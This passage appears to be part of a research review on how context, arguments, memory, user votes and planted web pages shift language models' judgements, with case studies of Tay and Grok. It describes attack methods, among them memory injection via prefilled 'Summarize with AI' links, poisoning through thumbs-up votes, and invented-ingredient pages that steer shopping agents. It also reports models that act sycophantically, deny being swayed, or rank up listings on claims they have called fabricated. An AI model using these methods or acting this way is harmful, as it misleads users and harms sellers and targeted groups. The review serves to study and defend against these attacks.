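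The effect of each strategy varied by model. Presenting the persuader as an authority raised Mistral's robustness on hate speech from 45.5 to 75.4, and polite wording made Llama 3.2-3B more resistant on general facts. Asking a model to state its confidence lowered robustness in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject; Qwen 2.5-7B's score on hate speech, for example, fell from 61.1 to 4.9.

Huang and colleagues then trained each model on 400 conversations in which it had given in. GPT-4o-mini's robustness rose from 60.1 to 98.6 and Mistral's from 35.7 to 79.3, while Llama 3.3-70B stayed at about 13. All those conversations pushed towards a wrong answer, so a model could also score well by never changing its answer. Only a test that also includes correct corrections, as the benchmark DuET-PD does, can rule out that explanation.

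All of these models are fairly old, but newer ones also change their verdicts under argument. *Jagged Judges* (2026) had Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 argue against the verdicts of models acting as judges. On one set of yes-or-no safety judgements, Claude Opus overturned 45.9% of verdicts when the judge was a different model and 61.5% when the judge was also Claude Opus. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.4 were 68.7% and 49.5%. A hostile user who argues poorly could ask a model to write the arguments.

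### Training a better persuader

In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how persuasive four models were by asking them to convince a listener of false claims, such as that a writer had worked in a different city. When the models chose their own approach, they were fairly repetitive. Even the best persuader convinced its listeners no more than half the time, and GPT-4o was by far the hardest to convince.

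The researchers then had each model try to persuade a copy of itself using one of eleven assigned strategies. Llama-3.1-8B's success rate rose from 29.0% to 41.6% when the argument stressed scarcity, and Qwen-2.5-7B's rose from 44.4% to 55.3% with repetition. In all four models, flattery did worse than using no strategy, and no single strategy was best for every model and subject.

Ju and colleagues then used 3,000 facts to train three of the models to prefer whichever strategy had worked. The trained models did better under most of the assigned strategies. When they had to choose a strategy themselves, which is the real test of adaptive persuasion, Llama improved by only 1.3 points and Falcon by 1.6, while Qwen got worse by 3.6. Success rates also fell when the researchers reworded the question afterwards, so some listeners had probably picked up a phrase without adopting the false fact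 more generally.

### Moral dilemmas

On moral questions, a model's response to an argument depends on how far the argued position is from the model's own view. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models 78 dilemmas with answers on a seven-point scale, then argued for positions at different distances from each model's first answer. They tracked the probability of each answer, so they could detect shifts even when a model's top choice stayed the same.

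Most models moved readily towards a view one or two points away, covering 30% to 50% of the distance. When the argument was for a view four or more points away, they covered only 7% to 24%. They lost some confidence in their first answer but put almost no probability on the one proposed. The study didn't test whether a series of short steps could move a model to a distant view.

False claims about a model's own earlier answers strongly influenced older models. When the researchers falsely told GPT-4o that it had previously given a certain answer, it favoured that answer in 91% of trials. The rate was 44% when they attributed the answer to the user and 17% when they attributed it to another AI. Newer models were much less affected, and GPT-5.4 adopted the supposed earlier answer in 12% of trials. Once a model had adopted a planted position, a counterargument often failed to change it. The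 share of planted positions that survived ranged from 26% to 47% in seven of the models and was 86% in Qwen-2.5. A later user who tries to correct a planted view may therefore find it harder to remove than it was to plant.

Wang and Koch also had three copies of a model argue with a fourth. The two weaker models' confidence fell steadily with each additional opponent, while the five stronger models kept their position as long as one copy agreed with them. When all three copies disagreed, the stronger models changed their position 41.5% of the time and the weaker ones 91.5%.

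The way a dilemma is told also affects models' moral judgements. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that four models' judgements mostly stayed the same after superficial edits but changed with the narrator's point of view. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), nearly all of 22 models shifted their choices when the researchers added morally relevant circumstances. People shift their choices too, but the models that agreed with people on the plain dilemmas didn't necessarily react to the added circumstances as people did.

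### One sentence about a group

The experiment closest to a planted association used very short appeals, most of them a single sentence stating something like a user's preference or a survey result. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked five model families which of two groups to save from death, such as Americans or Nigerians, or rich or poor people. They also used the BBQ bias benchmark, without its "unknown" option, and a set of everyday dilemmas. They asked each question once without an appeal and once with an appeal favouring each side.

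The cues shifted choices by 15.0 percentage points on average in the life-saving task, 17.7 on BBQ and 12.3 on the everyday dilemmas. Repeating the questions without a cue shifted choices by only 1.1 to 2.5 points. In an extreme case, one sentence about what a good assistant would do moved DeepSeek's choices about old people from 47% to either 2% or 95%, depending on the sentence's direction.

Some cues backfired. On BBQ, 10.5% of the significant effects went against the cue, as did 73% of those for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. When the researchers asked about such cases afterwards, the models usually identified the cue correctly but denied that it had affected them. Users therefore can't rely on a model to tell them whether an earlier message has swayed it.

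Some of the results are encouraging for the hospital user. Without a cue, the models chose the poorer person 68% of the time on BBQ questions about negative traits, but they were considerably easier to steer away from that stereotype than further towards it. Reasoning also weakened the effect of emotional appeals and user preferences. However, it made the models much more responsive to worked examples, so the hostile user's original twelve drafts might work better on a reasoning model than an argument would.

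These choices concern real groups, so they are better evidence than refusals or trivia. Still, Blandfort and colleagues forced models to make a choice they could normally decline, and the cue usually named the group to favour, which a neutral request wouldn't do.

### Context that argues for nothing

Text that makes no argument can still change a model's political answers. In *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, D'Avenia and Basile (2025) put the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article before each of the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test. The test scores answers on an economic and a social scale, each from −10 to 10. They varied the wording in 40 ways to separate the paragraph's effect from the question's.

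Paragraphs about a table, a bottle, a cup and a plate each moved the main model about one point to the right on the economic scale. That is roughly the gap the test's publishers reported between Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton in 2016, although the two were much further apart on the social scale. A paragraph about Trump moved the model 5.25 points to the right, and one about Barack Obama moved it 1.58 points to the left.

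The model sometimes wrote as if it were the politician or the sink, so part of the effect may come from the persona-taking that Berczi and colleagues found with biographical facts. The main results come from a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its refusals removed, because the ordinary version took no clear stance about 35% of the time. Everyday objects had little effect on Mistral. These results are too limited to expect the same shift in a large commercial model, but they are a reason to compare the effect of any political persuasion with that of a control text of similar length.

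### Facts, safety, morals and politics

The studies applied very different amounts of pressure, which the comparison has to take into account.

| Subject | Source and pressure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | Huang and colleagues: up to four rounds of false argument | 56.5% of answers became wrong, on average |
| Medicine | Huang and colleagues: the same | 82.0% |
| Hate speech | Huang and colleagues: the same | 62.3% |
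| Requests about regulated drugs | Meincke and colleagues: one appeal | Compliance rose by 16 points |
| Safety requests and moral dilemmas combined | Geng and colleagues: debate, or ten rounds of information | 24.4% to 72.7% of answers changed |
| Politics | Geng and colleagues: long reading | 6.7% to 27.2% of answers changed |
| Politics | Geng and colleagues: web research | 1.7% to 10.8% of answers changed |

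The results for facts and politics aren't directly comparable, so although models seem easiest to sway on facts and hardest on politics, the difference may come from how they were tested. The figures for facts come from six older models facing arguments written to mislead them, while most of the political texts weren't about the survey questions. None of these studies tested GPT-5 in a ten-round argument about a political issue such as gun control.

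Comparisons within a single study are more reliable, but they don't produce a single ranking of models. Wang and Koch repeated their test with 17 factual questions, and Qwen-3.7-Max, which had moved readily on moral dilemmas, didn't move at all. Among the models that Huang and colleagues tested, Mistral was much firmer on hate speech than on facts, and Llama 3.3-70B was the reverse. To find out whether users can argue a model into a judgement about a group, a developer would have to test it on that kind of judgement, because its record on facts could be misleading.

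## Associations that outlast a conversation or reach other people

When the hostile user closes the chat, the twelve drafts no longer affect the model, and the next conversation starts from its ordinary priors. The user can still publish what the model wrote, but only one text at a time, and anyone who reads the whole chat can see where the slant came from.

Planted associations can outlast a conversation or reach other people through memory, retraining and web pages. An assistant's memory can bring a planted judgement back in the same person's later conversations. Retraining can build it into weights that every user shares. A web page that contains it can affect any assistant that finds the page in a search. In each case, the person who receives the slanted answer may not know about the text that caused it, and so may have no reason to discount the answer.

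Corrections can persist and spread in the same way. If the hospital user's assistant remembered to use names or "they" in notices, nobody would have to paste in the dozen examples again.

### What an assistant remembers about its user

Memory features mostly work by saving short notes about a person, such as their job or preferred tone, and adding them to the context of later conversations. This doesn't change the model's weights, so deleting a note should end its direct effect.

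In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues at MIT and Penn State tested how such notes affect sycophancy, which means agreeing with a view only because the user holds it. For two weeks, 38 American college students replaced their usual chatbot with one that ran on GPT-4.1 Mini and kept each student's messages in one long conversation. The students asked an average of 90 questions each, and their conversations averaged about 34,000 tokens.

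The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of everyday conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?". They had adapted the descriptions from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be at fault. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't hint that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies and agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 81.5% of the cases they checked.

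Each model answered with no context, with a student's real conversations, and with a memory profile a model had distilled from them. The table shows the share of sycophantic replies without context and the percentage-point change with each kind of context.

| Model | No context | Real conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
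| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations, even though it contained less information. Jain and colleagues suspect that the facts in the profile mattered less than the instruction that came with it to personalise the reply, which the conversations didn't include. Two other results fit this explanation. A model's understanding of a student's personality made no significant difference to how much it agreed with them, and random conversations unrelated to the student also raised agreement, by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. Jain told MIT News, in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its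 content.

The content of the conversations did matter for political explanations. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to explain one possible government policy on each of ten subjects, such as immigration and taxes. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views, from 1 to 4. Adding the students' conversations made no significant difference on average, but it did raise the ratings when the model could infer the student's politics. Students whose views the model had described very accurately gave higher ratings than students whose views it couldn't guess, by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

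The political shift is small, but users didn't request it. A student who asked for an explanation of a policy got one closer to what they already thought, and probably would have seen nothing unusual in it. Over months, such answers could strengthen a user's existing judgement of a group, even if the user never argued for it. But the study ran for only two weeks and didn't measure whether anyone's views changed.

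Jain and colleagues couldn't test the memory systems inside commercial products, so they built a simple one. Llama's figures should also be treated with caution, because the researchers had to exclude 38% of its real-conversation contexts after the model produced gibberish. The GPT-5.1 result suggests that a model can receive at least this kind of profile without becoming more agreeable.

### Advertisers writing to the memory

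The notes in those profiles came from the students' own conversations, but other people can also try to write them. Microsoft (2026) reported that companies had begun putting hidden requests behind website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking such a button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled message, which contains a request for a summary and another to remember the company as a trusted source.

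Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 different messages of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies, all real businesses, in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law. One of the companies sold security products. The most aggressive messages were written to store whole passages of marketing copy. The researchers traced the practice to free, ready-made tools whose makers advertise them as a way to get AI systems to cite a site more often.

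The advertiser's message arrives in the user role, so the assistant may save it as the user's own preference and apply it weeks later. By then the user may have forgotten the click, and a recommendation of that company would look like independent advice. Ranking users below developers wouldn't help, because the advertiser's message would still have the same rank as the user's own messages.

Businesses here are trying to plant a plainly value-laden association, "trusted source", in ordinary people's assistants. The report provides good evidence of the attempts but much less information about whether they succeed. Microsoft counted messages but did not measure how many people clicked or how later recommendations changed. Its example of an executive who signs a bad contract after clicking a button is hypothetical. Success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers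 could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had earlier reported in Microsoft's Copilot.

A stored note of this kind still affects only one account, and most assistants let the user read and delete it. Changes to the weights are harder to find and undo.

### One user's votes

Many chat products let users give a reply a thumbs up or down, and companies may use those votes in later training. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) showed how one user could get around an apparent protection against abuse, which is that voters can only judge what the model has written. A second apparent protection is that other voters should outnumber anyone with a grudge.

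The attacker prompts the model so that it gives either an ordinary answer or a planted one, with roughly equal chances, then votes for the planted answer whenever it appears or against the ordinary one. The even odds matter because the attacker can't vote for a planted answer that never appears, and voting would change little if the model always gave it.

Hilel and colleagues trained on the votes with a common method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. For each vote, the training tries to reduce this quantity:

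loss = 1 − σ(f·β·[r − z])

σ is the sigmoid function from the belief-updating formula, and f is 1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down. r is the logarithm of the ratio of the reply's new probability to its old one. z measures how far the model's replies to that prompt have moved overall, and β controls how closely training keeps the model to its earlier version. A thumbs up therefore raises r, making the reply more probable.

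The vote rewards the planted answer only as a response to the attacker's strange prompt. The attack works because the change also affects the model's answers to ordinary questions that don't contain that prompt.

In the first test, the researchers planted claims about an invented animal called a wag. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 votes, of which 200 came from the simulated attacker. They asked the model questions with two possible answers and counted how often it gave the planted answer a higher probability. That share rose from 5% before training to 51% afterwards. It reached 65% when the attacker's prompts also included an ordinary question about wags, and 97% when the attacker could write the model's replies directly, which users can't do.

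The second test used four false news reports about the American economy and well-known companies, such as a sudden 9% fall in the stock market. The untrained model already preferred the false report about a third of the time, and 250 to 1,000 planted votes generally raised that to between 75% and 87%. Ordinary votes diluted the effect only a little. With 1,000 planted votes, the model preferred the false report 85% of the time alongside 2,000 ordinary votes and 73% alongside 10,000. Scores on a test of general knowledge barely changed, so a company that checked only for lost ability would have missed the effect.

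These numbers assume that the company trains on votes without filtering out odd prompts or limiting how many votes count from one account. The attacker also supplied a large share of the data: 10% in the first test, and still 9% when 1,000 planted votes were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. The study doesn't show what would happen in a product with millions of voters, where one person's thousand votes would be a tiny fraction. The ordinary votes were also easy to overcome, because they were unrelated to the planted claims and came from a dataset the model had already trained on. Real users might vote against a false report when they saw one.

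All the tests used one small model and one training method. They planted factual claims and, in a third test, insecure computer code, but no judgements about whether a group is good or bad. Hilel and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers made a model more favourable towards chosen names by adding a few training examples, but those attackers could write both the prompts and the replies. Votes alone could probably do the same for a little-known company. The experiments did not test whether votes could plant a judgement that post-training discourages, such as contempt for a nationality.

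Companies train models on user votes, sometimes with unexpected results. Hilel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 disclosure that training on user feedback had made a model unacceptably sycophantic. The sycophancy came from many people's honest preferences, with no attacker involved.

### Planted pages and invented dangers

Someone may be able to influence an assistant through web pages, without using its memory or training data. An agent, a model that can use tools such as web search, reads new pages while it works, and anyone can publish a page. Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, studied how a seller could use this to make an agent rank the seller's product above competing products.

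Suppose a seller of sports clothes adds a sentence saying that a shirt contains no "blizyester", which is true because blizyester doesn't exist. An agent comparing shirts doesn't know the word, so it looks it up and finds pages, planted by the seller, that link blizyester to dementia. The agent then prefers this shirt and rates the others lower, though their sellers have never heard of blizyester. The seller has influenced the choice without saying anything false about the shirt or mentioning a competitor.

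An invented word suits this purpose better than a real one. A model already has a lot of information about mercury, and few sellers could plausibly mention it in a description of a shirt. If the seller chose cotton, the model's priors would contradict the planted pages. The model has no prior about an unknown word, and the belief-updating formula predicts the fastest change in that case. A search also wouldn't find any honest pages about the word to compete with the planted ones. Developers can't simply train models to dismiss unfamiliar words, because new materials, medicines and laws appear after every model's training ends.

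Davidson and colleagues call this an on-policy attack because developers want a model to take each step: accept that it doesn't know everything, be careful about possible harm and give a clear recommendation. A filter that looks for instructions or harmful requests won't detect the attack, because it contains neither.

### How agents' rankings changed

The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on real listings for beauty products, supplements, jobs and holiday rentals. Each model ranked seven listings at a time, one of which included the sentence about an invented ingredient or condition. The main measure was how often the model ranked that listing in the top two, which would happen 29% of the time by chance.

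They wrote short texts that looked like search results from academic journals and gave them to the models in different ways, without putting anything on the web. The table shows averages across the models, with the marked listing in the middle of the list.

| Listings | Sentence only | With planted text from a simulated search | With planted text from the user, before the listings |
|---|---|---|---|
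| Beauty products | 39% | 56% | 100% |
| Jobs | 40% | 50% | 93% |
| Holiday rentals | 41% | 46% | 71% |
| Supplements | 23% | 35% | 99% |

The last column is an upper bound, since a real user is unlikely to paste in a seller's false claims before asking for advice. The simulated search is closer to the attack, but its results varied by model. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the marked listing higher in most categories. GPT-5.4 and the two Grok models mostly ranked it about the same as they would have otherwise, or lower. Davidson and colleagues think the models differ because some developers train theirs to give less weight to text from tools than to text from users. More reasoning made little difference.

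GPT-5.4 may have been resistant partly because it disregarded the sentence. In a sample of its explanations for job and rental rankings, it almost never mentioned the sentence, and when it did mention it in product rankings, it tended to treat it as clumsy writing. The results for rentals were weaker partly because some invented conditions sounded like protections for tenants, so several models took their absence as a bad sign.

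The attack also works only if the agent searches for the word. Both Claude models did so reliably, and within each company's range the stronger model searched more often than the weaker one. Davidson and colleagues call their search rates lower bounds because they allowed only one search per task. But in this test they also told the agent to take whatever steps it needed to be confident about any ingredients or conditions, which comes close to inviting it to look up a strange ingredient. Agents with plainer instructions might search less.

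The planted texts linked a word to harm, and the published examples also included advice on how to treat the competitors. They warned that an item may contain the substance even if its listing doesn't mention it. Claude Opus 4.8 used this argument in 30% to 78% of the sampled explanations, depending on the category. The association might have had a smaller effect without that advice.

### Knowing that a claim is fake

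When Davidson and colleagues asked directly whether the planted text was genuine, seven of the eight models identified it as fake in at least 98% of trials. But the models almost never mentioned the problem while ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it most often, in no more than 10% of the explanations that followed a simulated search. In one case, it called the text fabricated and still moved the listing up.

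This is more rational than it sounds. If a danger is probably invented but might be real, and the products are otherwise alike, the user loses nothing by choosing the one without it. With beauty products, Claude often checked the ingredient lists and saw that none of the seven contained the substance, but in one such case it still counted the explicit promise as reassuring. Favoring products that make the promise harms sellers who didn't make it and users who end up with a worse product.

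Telling agents to distrust anything unfamiliar wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent suspicious enough to ignore blizyester would also ignore many real warnings about new substances. The researchers asked the models to rate how real various names seemed, then calculated how often a real name was rated above an invented one, where 1 means always and 0.5 means no better than guessing. The result was between 0.98 and 1 for long-established ingredients and laws, but only 0.56 to 0.71 for real ones that first became public between February and September 2026.

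This experiment is the closest so far to a planted association in ordinary use, because the user makes a neutral request and a judgement from someone else's text changes a decision. However, the planted text always appeared, with no other results, whereas a real seller would first have to get pages into a search engine. The study also didn't test the attack with a familiar substance. The claim that it is easier to attach a judgement to an unknown word therefore depends on the argument about priors and on earlier tests with invented names, where Du and colleagues found that context had more influence.

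Existing rules for sellers don't cover the practice. Davidson and colleagues reviewed the policies of 15 shopping, job and rental sites. All required sellers to tell the truth about their listings, which this seller does, but none prohibited content written to steer an AI agent.

### Tay, 2016

When a chatbot is public, strangers can read what one user gets it to write. Microsoft learned this in March 2016, when it released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Tay came before today's large language models, but Microsoft also wanted it to adapt to its users. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay was supposed to get smarter with more conversation and would record its chats to tailor its language to individual users.

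Within hours, Tay was repeating racist and political abuse and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users" to misuse Tay's ability to comment. Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised two days after the launch for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets".

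Users supplied the abuse, some of them deliberately, but Microsoft chose to make Tay adapt to whoever spoke to it and to let it post in public from the first day. Tay could repeat a user's words without learning anything, so some of its worst posts may be little evidence of what it had picked up. The abuse it composed itself is more worrying because it suggests that hostile messages had influenced its later posts. In both cases, a few people's input reached others who had never talked to Tay.

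### Grok, July 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, can reply publicly to people on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted a series of antisemitic replies. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reported that Grok repeatedly used the phrase "every damn time". PolitiFact recorded one reply in which the chatbot praised a response "through camps and worse" as effective.

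Musk explained the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". His explanation describes a model that users can steer too easily, but omits what xAI had done to make it that way.

xAI had been changing Grok's instructions for some time. Fortune (2025) reported that a new system prompt instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. Then, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI released a software update that accidentally restored old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

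xAI later published its own investigation, which the software developer Willison (2025) quoted at length. Its engineers had run experiments on the instructions to find the lines responsible. One told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to match the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and a third asked for engaging, humanlike replies. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown, including hate speech earlier in the same thread.

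Users wrote the hateful posts, and some probably hoped Grok would join in, but xAI had told the model to follow their lead. A user of an ordinary chatbot has to supply a dozen examples or a persona to get that effect, whereas on X a single hateful thread could be enough. The instruction also applied to everyone at once, which no user's prompt does. This is xAI's account of its own product, but the company accepts more of the blame in it than Musk did in his remark, which makes it somewhat more credible.

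Grok was open to influence from users, but corrections didn't last. Some of the posts concerned a person named Steinberg who seems not to have existed. CBS News reported that Grok admitted this error several times but kept mentioning Steinberg, sometimes later in the same conversation. A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is also weak evidence of the cause. PolitiFact recorded that Grok attributed its posts to "an earlier model iteration", whereas xAI investigated and blamed the instructions.

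xAI removed the old instructions, but the episode had already left traces on the web. During it, Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", and the name became a popular joke. A week later, Willison described a new problem that xAI had found in Grok 4. When someone asked the model for its surname, it had none to give, so it searched the web and found the joke. Nobody needed to plant those pages. The model had no answer of its own, and the most prominent text about it supplied one.

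xAI's remedy was a new line in the system prompt telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. That works for a company whose own chatbot is the subject. A private person or a small business with the same problem can't add a line to anyone's system prompt.

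## Can a model accept correction and still resist manipulation?

xAI solved Grok's surname problem by telling the model to disregard a whole class of text. That costs little when the text is a joke about the chatbot. The same rule applied to everything users write would also shut out the hospital user, who is right about the pronouns. A developer needs a model that changes its answer for good reasons and otherwise keeps it, and some researchers doubt that a model that learns from its context can do both.

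### Millière's argument

The philosopher Raphaël Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, turned this doubt into an argument. It has roughly four steps:

1. In-context learning makes language models useful. Before it, anyone who wanted to translate, summarise or classify text had to train a separate model for each task. Now one model can do all three from a few examples or an instruction.
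2. Attacks use the same ability. A model picks up a pattern of harmful answers in the same way as a pattern of translations.
3. Post-training makes harmful behaviour less likely but doesn't erase it, so the right context can bring it back.
4. Developers therefore can't reliably remove the weakness without making models less useful.

For the second step, Millière draws on research suggesting that a transformer does something like training while it reads, building a temporary objective from the examples and getting better at meeting it. A harmful prompt would then work like brief harmful fine-tuning, which is also how Chen and colleagues later described many-shot attacks. Millière acknowledges that most of this research used toy models.

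The experiments on many-shot prompts support the second and third steps fairly well. Anil and colleagues found that harmful and harmless tasks followed the same kind of curve, and Arora and colleagues found that examples could still bring out behaviour that instruction tuning had suppressed. The fourth step doesn't follow from the others, because people use the same ability to read honest and fraudulent letters but can learn to treat them differently. Ackerman and Panickssery's small model is a modest counterexample, since it could still learn from examples after training had flattened its many-shot curve.

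Millière calls the weakness "inherently challenging" to constrain, but he does not say that constraining it is impossible. He allows that the link between usefulness and vulnerability might disappear in larger models, though he saw no evidence of that in 2023.

### A theorem about prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved something close to the third step. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved (P₋) and one well behaved (P₊):

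P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad source before the model reads anything. It has nothing to do with the exponents in the earlier formulas. The theorem needs three assumptions:

- α is greater than zero, however small.
- The bad source stays bad whatever it reads. If every sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good), the source's average score never rises above some negative number γ.
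- The two sources stay distinguishable. When the text comes from the bad source, each further sentence favours that source over the good one by more than β on average, measured as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio.

The rest is Bayes' rule. Each sentence of bad text multiplies the odds of the bad source by about e^β, so enough sentences will outweigh any starting value of α. For any small number ε, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

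(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

If β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 4.4 sentences when α is one in a hundred million and 6.3 when α is one in a trillion. So if training made the bad behaviour ten thousand times rarer, an attacker would need about two more sentences.

Wolf and colleagues extended the result to some common defences. A protective system prompt increases the amount of text an attacker needs in proportion to the system prompt's length. Generating several replies and choosing the best one adds only the logarithm of the number of replies, divided by β. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good source, so an attacker who starts gently needs more text in total.

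Wolf and colleagues also tried the method on Llama 2 13B chat. They fine-tuned a copy to behave badly, used it as a stand-in for the bad source and gave its text to the original model. The fitted values predicted a switch after about three sentences, close to what happened, and a protective prompt delayed the switch by about one sentence. For both traits they tested, agreeableness and opposition to immigration, β was about five times as large in the chat model as in the pretrained one. From this they conjecture that post-training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

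The result depends heavily on the assumption about β, which makes every sentence count about as much as the last. Bigelow and colleagues found instead that each further example adds less. Wolf and colleagues also treat a version in which β shrinks as the prompt grows, but if it shrank fast enough, a strong enough prior would hold, as in the belief-updating formula.

The theorem also concerns only the next sentence, and it assumes that someone can score every sentence as good or bad. It has no term for usefulness. The prompts it constructs consist of bad text, unlike a correction about nurses' pronouns. So it shows that attacks on a model of this kind always exist, but it doesn't show that a defence would have to block corrections as well.

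### From learning in context to conflicting norms

Millière has since changed his diagnosis. In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), he treats attacks that use examples as only one of four kinds and gives most weight to those that set a model's norms against each other. Developers want models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims can conflict. For example, a student preparing for a debate may need a one-sided case for an ugly position, but the same text could serve as propaganda. Millière argues that post-training gives a model only shallow habits, so its reply follows whichever norm the prompt stresses most.

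People can stop and weigh conflicting norms. Millière borrows an example from the philosopher W. D. Ross, in which a duty to keep a promise gives way to a stronger duty to prevent an accident. Millière wants developers to train models to notice such conflicts too, judge how much each norm matters in the situation, resolve them on principle and act on the result.

This view is more hopeful than the one from 2023, because if deliberation could fix the weakness, it wouldn't be an unavoidable result of learning from context. Millière says that nobody yet knows how to achieve this with an acceptable margin of safety, and his evidence is mixed. The reasoning of DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, sometimes included a safety concern, but the model complied anyway. But when OpenAI trained its o1 model to reason about written safety rules, the model gave fewer harmful answers and also refused fewer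 legitimate requests. Under a strict trade-off, reducing one of those errors would have increased the other. On one benchmark, o1 still failed against 28% of attacks that used the most effective techniques.

To the objection that people can deliberate and still fall for manipulation, Millière replies that they mostly fall for it when they fail to deliberate, for example under time pressure or stress, and that machines need not share those limits. The hostile user with the twelve drafts is a harder case for him. Nothing in that prompt visibly sets helpfulness against harmlessness, so a model would have to notice the slant before it had any conflict to weigh.

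### Counting corrections as well as mistakes

Experiments can partly test the fourth step of the 2023 argument, but many count only how often a model changes its answer. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), casual and confident objections changed 84.5% of answers, both right and wrong.

In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) counted both kinds of change. He gave small open models multiple-choice questions and recorded their answers. A simulated user then said the answer seemed wrong and asked whether the model was sure, without giving a reason. The model wrote a reply, and Lee read its final answer from the next-token probabilities.

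Let a be the share of questions the model answers correctly at first. The cave rate, k, is the share of those right answers that become wrong after the objection. The correction rate, c, is the share of the wrong answers that become right. Wrong answers make up 1 − a of the total, so the model gains (1 − a)c and loses ak. The change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

When Qwen3-4B had room for a full reply, its initial accuracy (a) was 0.66. It corrected 0.432 of its wrong answers (c) and abandoned 0.136 of its right ones (k). Out of 1,000 questions, it corrected about 147 of 340 wrong answers and abandoned about 90 of 660 right ones. That is a net gain of 57 questions, or 5.7 percentage points, which matches the measured gain.

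| Model and test | Reply limit (tokens) | First accuracy | Cave rate | Correction rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 96 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 1,024 | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
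| Qwen3-4B, science | 96 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 1,024 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B, science | 1,024 | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

Setting Δ to zero gives a break-even accuracy of c/(c + k). Objections help a model whose initial accuracy is below that figure and hurt one above it. For OLMo on science questions, the break-even accuracy is 74.2%, slightly below its initial accuracy of 76.6%, so it lost a little, though within the margin of error. At the same rates, a more accurate model loses more because it has fewer wrong answers to correct. With Qwen3-4B's rates from the example above, a model that started at 95% accuracy would lose almost 11 points.

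Longer replies raised the correction rate much more than the cave rate, so a test that cuts replies short can make objections look harmful when they aren't. But the models gave their first answers without any reasoning, so much of the gain may come from working through the question. A user who had asked the model to show its reasoning might have got the same improvement.

### Does one tendency drive both?

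If caving and correcting came from the same tendency to give way, developers couldn't reduce one without reducing the other. Lee found signs of this when models had no room to reason. He used activation steering to push Qwen3-4B towards keeping its answers, then read its new answer immediately, without having it write a reply. The steering made the model more stubborn overall. Its cave rate fell from 6.1% to 0% and its correction rate fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, while its accuracy stayed the same.

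Lee also trained a probe on the models' activations to separate the wrong answers they would keep from those they would correct, then used it to predict which right answers they would abandon. When replies were cut short, the probe did better than chance in all three models he tested, and it improved on predictions from the models' confidence alone. With full replies, it added nothing to those predictions. He recorded the activations just after the objection, before the model had written anything, so the difference between short and full replies must arise during the reply.

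These results suggest that caving and correcting are no longer linked once a model can finish its reasoning. They don't show that steering could then reduce caving without also reducing correcting, because Lee steered Qwen only in tests where it gave no written reply. He did let OLMo write replies of up to 256 tokens while he steered it, but the effect was no different from steering in a random direction.

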